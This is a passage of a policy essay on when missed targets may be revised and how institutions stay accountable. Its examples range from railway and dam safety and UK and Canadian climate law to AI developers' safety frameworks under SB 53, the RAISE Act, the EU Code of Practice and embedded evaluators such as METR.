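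| What "cannot" means | The railway's reason | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| No method exists | No known measure would bring deaths below seven | A new limit of seven, until someone finds a method |
| Not by this date | The barriers take three more years to build | A later deadline with the same limit |
| Not with this budget | The barriers cost more than the company has set aside | Nothing, until someone has decided whether to spend more |
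| Not alone | Local authorities must approve the road closures | A separate target for the part the company controls |

Institutions often call a target impossible when they lack the money to meet it. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that a goal that would take half of national income is attainable only in a very restricted sense, because reaching it would wreck the country's other goals. Smaller conflicts are common. *Making Climate Policy Efficient* (Hansson, Edvardsson Björnberg and Vredin Johansson, 2011) notes that money spent on cutting emissions may be unavailable for reducing poverty and disease. Such conflicts are good reasons to debate priorities, but they do not show that a target is impossible.

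Past results alone don't show whether changing a target is justified either. Matts-Åke Belin, who studied Vision Zero, found that the road safety targets Sweden adopted in 1996 and 1998 were more or less unrealistic compared with the historical trend. Sweden missed its 2007 target, so the trend was a fair forecast. But any target meant to make people try harder will look unrealistic compared with a trend that reflects their past effort.

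The case for changing an impossible target is stronger if the target misdirects effort. Scotland's 2030 emissions target apparently did this by keeping ministers from publishing a climate plan. In 1999, the Norwegian economist Rune Elvik warned that eliminating road deaths might cost so much that society would have less to spend on preventing other deaths, and more people would die overall. His calculation relied on an assumed link between national income and mortality, which is hard to establish.

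Elvik's own earlier research suggests that ambitious targets can be useful. In a 1993 study of Norwegian counties, he found that those with highly ambitious numerical targets reduced their accident rates the most. In 2006, Wong and colleagues found that road deaths fell overall in 14 countries after they set numerical targets. Neither study proves that the targets caused the improvement, because governments already serious about safety may be more likely to set them. But an institution that blames its target for misdirecting effort should be able to name decisions it would have made differently without the target.

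To judge whether a revised target would do more good, the institution has to compare it with the best it could do under the old one, including by spending more, and not just with its recent failures. It also has to consider the people who relied on the old target. Edvardsson Björnberg cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that other people plan around an agent's principles. For example, parents may have chosen a school on the far side of a level crossing because the railway promised to make the crossing safe.

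The new objective may also be easier to reach because it is no longer what people wanted. Elsewhere in *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, Wildavsky discusses how governments that could not make people equally healthy turned to giving them equal access to doctors. Access to doctors is worth having, but providing it does not show that anyone is healthier.

### The case for holding firm

The strongest reason to keep a target that looks unattainable is that what an institution can achieve depends partly on what it attempts. Suppose the railway works hard towards a target of five deaths a year and gets down to six. If the limit had been eight, it would have stopped at eight. It would have met its target, but two more people would have died each year. A record of narrow misses can therefore be a sign that a target is working.

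Revising a target can also reward delay. Suppose two railways each promise to fit barriers at 200 crossings within ten years, and neither can fit more than 25 a year. One starts immediately, while the other does nothing for eight years and then says, truthfully, that it can fit only 50 in the time left. If the regulator cuts the second railway's target to 50, that railway benefits from its delay, and the first learns that starting early gained it nothing. Bevan and Hood describe a related problem in public services, where managers who expect this year's results to become next year's target have a reason not to do too well.

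Finally, relaxing a target does not reduce the harm. If the railway discovers that it cannot get deaths below seven a year, the two above its limit do not become acceptable. The company may need a new plan, but it still owes the people at risk an explanation.

These arguments have limits. Vaccinators cannot reach a district that an armed group has closed to them, however hard they work. The regulator can fine the idle railway for the eight lost years and still give it a deadline it can meet, so a realistic deadline doesn't have to reward delay. Keeping a target that an institution cannot reach does no more to reduce the harm than lowering it does.

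### Goals that nobody expects to reach

*Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) offers a "cautious defense" of goals that are out of reach from the start. It gives replies that weaken four objections to such goals: that they are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. Vision Zero is an example of how such replies can work.

The criticism that Vision Zero is imprecise is weak, since zero is an exact number and interim targets can supply the missing dates. The goal is far-reaching, but a road engineer can still ask which of two designs would kill fewer people. There is also little sign that the goal made Swedes give up. Road deaths in Sweden fell by more than 60% between 1997 and 2020, although safer cars account for some of the drop.

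The moral objection is harder to answer. One version is that a government should not promise protection it knows it cannot deliver. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that any number above zero would treat some deaths as acceptable. They add that governments do not ask workplace inspectors to find the ideal number of fatal accidents. This reply works if the government presents zero as something to work toward, but not if people take it as a forecast and rely on it.

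Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) tested Vision Zero against the criteria for rational goals and concluded that it was not irrational. Patrik Baard went further in the thesis *Sustainable Goals* (2014), arguing that it may be very difficult to match long-term environmental goals to known abilities, and that somewhat unrealistic goals can have important functions. Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg's *Cautious utopias* (2015) proposes making such goals *cautiously utopian* as a compromise. People who set a goal of this kind believe, without being certain, that they can achieve it and will still want it, and they leave it open to adjustment if the facts or their values change.

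That openness is sensible for a goal set 50 years ahead, but it does little to stop an institution from making excuses. The defence of utopian goals is also less useful for a target that already had a date. As Rosencrantz notes, it is never too late to achieve a goal that has no deadline. A railway can no longer miss its target if it replaces "no more than five deaths a year from 2030" with "a vision of zero deaths", even though the new goal sounds more ambitious.

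### When success depends on others

An institution may be able to reach its target only if others act too. Suppose ten factories discharge waste into a lake, and the water will be safe to drink if at least eight of them install filters. A filter costs £1 million, and safe water is worth £3 million to each factory. A factory's gain from installing a filter depends on how many of the other nine install one.

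| Other factories with filters | Effect of installing one more | Gain or loss to the factory that installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | The lake stays unsafe | Loses £1 million |
| Exactly seven | The lake becomes safe | Gains £2 million |
| Eight or nine | The lake was already safe | Loses £1 million |

A factory in the top row has a valid excuse, because its filter would cost money and protect nobody. A factory in the bottom row is *free riding*, or enjoying a benefit that others have paid for. But every factory can say that it would act if the others did. If all ten say this and wait, the excuse becomes true for each of them, because the other nine are not acting.

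The excuse is weaker when each contribution reduces harm than when harm falls only after enough parties contribute. If every filter prevented some illness, a factory that installed one alone would still do some good. To justify not installing one, it would need a further argument, such as that customers would switch to a dirtier competitor. Anthropic made a similar argument when it said that pausing alone might make the world less safe.

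Voluntary promises are particularly vulnerable to this problem. Hansson and colleagues list criticisms of voluntary environmental agreements, including free riding and the concern that companies know more about their own costs than the government does. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company can't act alone or doesn't want to act.

A factory that blames other factories for a missed target can make this excuse more believable by promising to install a filter once seven others have signed the same promise. If at least eight sign, they all have to install filters, and any that refuses has broken its word. The factory can also set a target for its own waste alongside the shared target for the lake. The other factories' conduct may explain why the lake is still unsafe, but not why the factory missed a target it could have met by itself.

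### A dam-safety programme that is 60% complete

To see how these arguments apply to a single missed target, suppose a dam-safety agency promises in 2015 to strengthen 200 dangerous dams by 2025. Each dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and strengthening it cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000. By the deadline the agency has strengthened 120 dams, or 60%.

The expected number of failures a year is now

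120 × 0.0001 + 80 × 0.001 = 0.092

or about one every 11 years. It was 0.2, one every five years, when the programme began. It would be 0.02, one every 50 years, if the agency had finished. The 80 remaining dams account for 87% of the danger that is left, whatever the reason the agency has not strengthened them.

**The work is technically impossible.** Suppose engineers discover that the 80 dams stand on ground too weak to support any reinforcement. The case for revising the target is then strong, because any money the agency spent on reinforcement would be wasted when it could protect people in other ways.

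The agency can't strengthen the other 80 dams, but it could lower the water behind them, remove some of them, or help people move away. If lower water cuts each of those dams' chance of failing to 1 in 4,000 a year, the expected number of failures across all 200 falls to 0.032 a year, or one every 31 years. The agency would have achieved 93% of the reduction in expected failures it originally promised, despite strengthening only 60% of the dams. It should therefore drop its target of strengthening every dam and keep a target for the danger to people downstream.

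Nobody is to blame for the weak ground, but the agency may be to blame for promising to strengthen 200 dams before it had surveyed them, or for keeping quiet about the problem after finding it. If its engineers found the problem in 2017 and the agency didn't announce it until 2025, families spent eight years relying on a promise that the agency knew it could not keep.

**The work was never funded.** Suppose the engineers know how to strengthen all 80 dams for £5 million each, £400 million in total, but the government never provided the money. The agency has to set a new date because the old one has passed, but it has no reason to accept a lower level of safety. The new date depends on how much the government provides each year. The work would take ten years at £40 million a year, or five years at £80 million.

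The government might reply that it had better uses for £400 million. If a failure kills 100 people on average, strengthening the 80 dams would save about 7.2 lives a year, or 360 over 50 years, at roughly £1.1 million per life. If hospitals could save a life for half that, the government would have a serious argument for funding hospitals first. The people below the dams could answer that the state built the dams and exposed them to a danger they never agreed to. Either side may be right, but their disagreement is about priorities, so the government cannot settle it by calling the work impossible.

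In this version, if the agency asked for the money every year and warned what would happen without it, the ministers or legislators who refused are mainly to blame. If the agency never asked, it shares the blame.

**Neglect made the work impossible.** Real cases can combine both versions. Suppose the 80 dams were repairable in 2015, but the government put off paying for repairs until the dams had deteriorated too far to strengthen.

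| Why 80 dams remain | What should happen to the target | Who is to blame for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ground was always too weak | Protect people by other means | Nobody, unless the agency promised carelessly or hid the problem |
| The government did not pay | Keep the standard and set a funded date | Whoever refused the money or failed to ask for it |
| The government delayed until repair became impossible | Protect people by other means | Whoever caused the delay |

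In the last case, the government is right to change the target but is still to blame for having to. The choice of a new target depends on what can protect people from now on, while blame depends on what officials knew and could have done earlier. If outsiders excuse the government because the revision is sensible, officials can escape blame by waiting until repair is impossible. But if outsiders oppose the revision to punish the government, people below the dams may lose the protection of lower water levels.

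## Rules that keep an institution answerable when targets change

To decide who was to blame for the 80 unfinished dams, outsiders would need to know when the engineers found the weak ground and who refused the money. An agency that has missed its target has little reason to volunteer these facts, but a law, a treaty or a contract can require it to disclose them.

### Six questions about a changed target

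An outsider can ask six questions about any change to a target. They are based on Bovens's three stages of accountability, though he did not write about changing targets. The railway illustrates each question.

1. *Did the institution declare the miss on the original terms?* The railway should report nine deaths against a limit of five before it mentions a new limit.
2. *Does it publish the old and new measures together?* If it starts counting near misses, it should keep publishing deaths, so that anyone can re-score its record.
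3. *Do its reasons separate "could not" from "chose not to"?* "The barriers arrived late" may conceal a decision to order them late.
4. *Did someone other than the performer review the change?* A regulator who learns of the new limit from the company's annual report has reviewed nothing.
5. *Did the institution make the change before anyone knew the result?* In January the railway cannot know how many people will die that year. In December it can fit the limit to the count.
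6. *Does any consequence or remedy follow?* A fine is a consequence, while extra barriers to make up for the lost year are a remedy.

Declaring the miss, publishing both measures and giving honest reasons belong to Bovens's informing stage. Outside review belongs to the questioning stage, and consequences belong to the judging stage. Timing affects all three stages, because changing the target early gives the forum a standard that nobody chose to suit the result.

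The answers to these questions don't show whether the new target is good. Hills's definition of fuel poverty would have been just as sound if a minister had introduced it without a review, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust it.

### Britain's rules for a missed carbon budget

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* limits the country's total emissions over five-year periods. By 31 May in the second year after a period ends, a minister must give Parliament the final figures, which determine whether the country stayed within the limit. If it did not, the minister must explain why and, as soon as is reasonably practicable, propose policies to compensate for the excess in later periods.

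The *Climate Change Act 2008* lets ministers change a carbon budget only after they get the Climate Change Committee's advice and show that the basis for the original decision has changed significantly. If the budget period has already begun, that change must have happened since it began. This makes it harder to loosen a budget just because the country is about to exceed it. A minister who changes the 2050 target in a way the committee did not recommend must publish the reasons.

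The Act also lets ministers, after taking the committee's advice, borrow up to 1% of the next period's budget. The budgets are 1,950 million tonnes for 2023–2027 and 1,725 million for 2028–2032, so ministers could borrow about 17 million tonnes. If emissions in the first period came to 1,960 million tonnes, ministers could meet the budget by borrowing 10 million, which would reduce the next budget to 1,715 million. If emissions came to 1,980 million, ministers would miss the budget even after borrowing the maximum.

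Ministers can carry forward as much of an unused carbon budget as they like. Britain came in 384 million tonnes under its budget for 2013–2017, and carrying all of that forward would have raised the next budget by 15%. The committee advised against carrying any of it forward, because the surplus came more from the recession and accounting changes than from climate policy. In 2019 the government carried forward 88 million tonnes anyway, to allow for revisions to the emissions statistics. The duty to take advice did not prevent this, but it gave the public an independent opinion to compare with the decision.

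Britain stayed within its first three carbon budgets, so no minister has yet had to explain a miss or propose how to make up the excess. Scotland's law contained a similar duty, and Scottish ministers missed most of their annual targets and published several catch-up reports.

A duty that applies before a target is missed has had more effect. According to ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, the government must prepare policies that can meet the budgets. In *Mind the Gap* (2016), ClientEarth complained that successive governments had dangerously neglected the Act and had failed to close the gap between their policies and the budget for 2023–2027. ClientEarth and two other groups later went to court.

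In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net-zero strategy unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033–2037 budget, but the government had not told Parliament about the shortfall. It published a new plan in March 2023, with estimates for individual policies. In May 2024 the court rejected that plan too, because the minister had assumed without good evidence that every policy would succeed in full. The government published another plan in October 2025.

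The rulings forced the government to disclose figures and reconsider its assumptions years before a miss. They did not directly cut emissions, and although a court can reject a bad plan, it cannot make ministers carry out its replacement.

### Canada's duty to explain

Wright writes in a law journal article, *Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act*, that Canada has set and missed emissions targets since the 1980s. In the preamble to the 2021 law of the same name, the government says it wants to improve accountability through additional reporting.

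If Canada misses its 2030 target, the minister must publish an assessment. According to Lexpert's *A guide to the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act*, this includes the reasons for the miss, the actions the government is taking or will take in response, and changes to its plans for later targets. This duty is weaker than Britain's because the minister has to describe a response but not propose how to make up for the excess emissions. Senator Rosa Galvez's *A Short Guide to the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act (CNZEAA)* notes that experts criticise the law for setting no other consequence.

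The duty is also slow to take effect. Canada normally completes a year's emissions figures in the spring two years later, so nobody will have to explain a missed 2030 target until 2032. When the government introduced the bill, Environmental Defence, a campaign group, objected that it would hold future governments to account but not the one proposing it. Parliament later added an interim objective for 2026 and earlier progress reports. If projections show Canada will miss its target, a progress report must describe further measures that could help Canada meet it.

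Galvez points out that the minister must establish a plan "for achieving" the target, so the government at least has to plan to meet it. This wording may prove more useful than the duty to explain, and it resembles the duty that campaigners used in Britain. Clean50's *The Canadian Net Zero Emissions Accountability Act* reports that Ecojustice, another environmental law charity, has brought a case, and suggests that the courts rather than Parliament may end up holding the country to its promises.

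### AI laws on changing a safety framework

AI developers change their safety frameworks far more often than governments change climate laws. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Two US states and the European Union now regulate these changes.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
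| Who must comply | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers | Developers of the most capable models that sign it |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Record what changed and why, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
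| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers to follow their own frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore face a penalty if it marked a safety goal in its framework as met while knowing that it had failed.

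The rules on changes are looser. The law does not define a "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance and explained the change only in a changelog. Explaining a similar change that way today might not satisfy the duty to publish a justification "clearly and conspicuously", but Anthropic could argue that the change was too minor for the duty to apply.

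The 30-day limit also lets a company act on a change before explaining it. Suppose a developer loosens a threshold on 1 March and releases a model under it on 5 March. The developer could arguably wait until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. It would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, but readers could compare them only with the old framework until it published the new text.

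Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could look there for evidence that the public never saw.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations, and developers may not retaliate against them. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

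An early dispute shows that the law may be hard to enforce, because a company can defend itself by pointing to unclear wording in rules it wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

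New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

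The amended law largely copies California's rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the same yearly review and the same duty to justify material changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* includes the 30-day limit and quotes a lawyer who predicts that developers will redact their frameworks more heavily than the reports they publish with each model.

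The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. The Code's main advantage is that the AI Office, a public authority, receives the unredacted framework within days of a change and can ask questions that journalists would not know to ask. Signatories need to publish only summaries for the public, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

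Penalties are also much larger in Europe. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

Laws that enforce a company's own promises give it a reason to keep them vague, because a developer can be penalised for exceeding a precise limit but has little to fear if it only promised to act "appropriately". OpenAI covers its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework, and says that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separating the two documents may simply make compliance clearer, but it could also leave the more demanding promises outside the text that regulators enforce.

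### Dates under the White House accord

The US government has chosen voluntary promises over new regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

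The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | Whether outsiders could detect a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
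| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying | Hardly, since the company only has to try |

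The companies control all of these actions, so a company that misses a deadline will have few good excuses. But the deadlines don't determine how demanding the standards must be, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it very little to do.

The companies' roadmaps will probably contain their own dated targets, which the companies may later want to change. The published commitments include no procedure for changing them. A rule adopted now, before anyone has missed a date, would be more credible than one written in response to a particular delay.

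### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that a company won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. The update says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

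Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. To assess how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free.

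Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR can disclose that Anthropic used this power and whether the findings depend significantly on what was removed. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot see most of the key evidence, but they at least know how much they are taking on trust.

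OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime.

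The clearest benefit so far came from METR reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration of Anthropic's research below a factor of two, but the private version, as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism it could not have made from the public report alone.

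Review can also change a document. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and published an original assessment, then an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. It included an appendix explaining how the two assessments differed and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly. Publishing both let readers see what the company had argued before the criticism as well as after it.

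Evaluators can question a company but cannot stop it. METR cannot delay a release or impose a fine, and it depends on Anthropic for continued access. Its published task is to assess risks, not to approve changes to the thresholds Anthropic uses to judge them. Access also does not guarantee a good review. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

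### The questions applied to six changes

The table applies the six questions to changes described in earlier sections. A result counts as known once a miss was practically certain, even if the deadline had not passed.

| Change | Miss declared on original terms | Old and new measures together | "Could not" separated from "chose not to" | Outside review of the change | Made before the result was known | Formal consequence or remedy |
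|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel poverty in England redefined, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| American train control deadline extended, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aichi biodiversity targets replaced, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scotland's 2030 climate target withdrawn, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| OpenAI's computing promise reworded, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
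| Anthropic's pause commitment withdrawn, 2026 | No miss to declare | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, narrowly | Partly |

Some of these answers are debatable. Scotland gets "partly" for its measures because the government publishes yearly emissions, but readers have to convert the old yearly targets into a five-year average to compare them with the new budget. It also gets "partly" for a remedy because ministers produced a new plan but did not have to make up the extra emissions. Anthropic replaced its old promise with Risk Reports and dated goals, which have some value but do not provide the same protection.

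OpenAI's timing is unclear because outsiders don't know how much computing power it had supplied when it reworded the promise. Anthropic changed its condition before anyone had determined that a model met the old one, but only two weeks after admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out. Timing is particularly hard to judge for if-then commitments because the company sees its test results before anyone else does.

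No institution in the table gets a clear "yes" for separating what it could not do from what it chose not to do. The railways had real technical difficulties, but some railways could have started sooner. An institution that admits to a choice invites blame for it, so an outside reviewer will usually have to draw the distinction. The polio programme's independent board does this by questioning officials directly.

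The answers should not be added up into a score. England's change to its fuel poverty target did well on openness and review, but nobody owed the households anything when the government missed its deadline. The biodiversity treaty's members admitted their failure frankly, but faced no demand from anyone with the power to make one.

### Whether disclosure matters without penalties

One objection to these rules is that an institution can explain its failures for years without correcting them. Canada's decades of missed targets and Scotland's catch-up reports support this objection. The American penalties for AI developers are also small. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that California's framework rules cover, and less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding. A company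 with a valuable model to release could treat such a fine as a minor expense.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it helps people who do have power, because they can act only if they find out in time. The British campaigners could not fine the government, but they used its legal duties and its own calculations to overturn two climate plans. An investor may refuse to buy shares in a company whose auditor has reported a failure, and an employee may recognise that a public statement is false and tell the attorney general.

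This reply is strongest where someone has the right to use the information. Britain's climate plans could be challenged because the law set a duty and gave courts a role. The biodiversity treaty gives no one a comparable right to use its reports. Evaluators inside AI companies are somewhere between the two. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and five days later Anthropic disclosed its decision that the AI research threshold had been met. The timing suggests a connection, but the public record does not show that METR's work prompted the decision.

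Lawmakers could make the existing AI rules more useful without raising fines. They could require a developer that changes a threshold to publish the change before releasing a model under it, and to state how its existing models would be classified under both the old and new wording. OpenAI would then have to say whether Astra still counted as Critical under its next framework, and a false answer would itself break the law.
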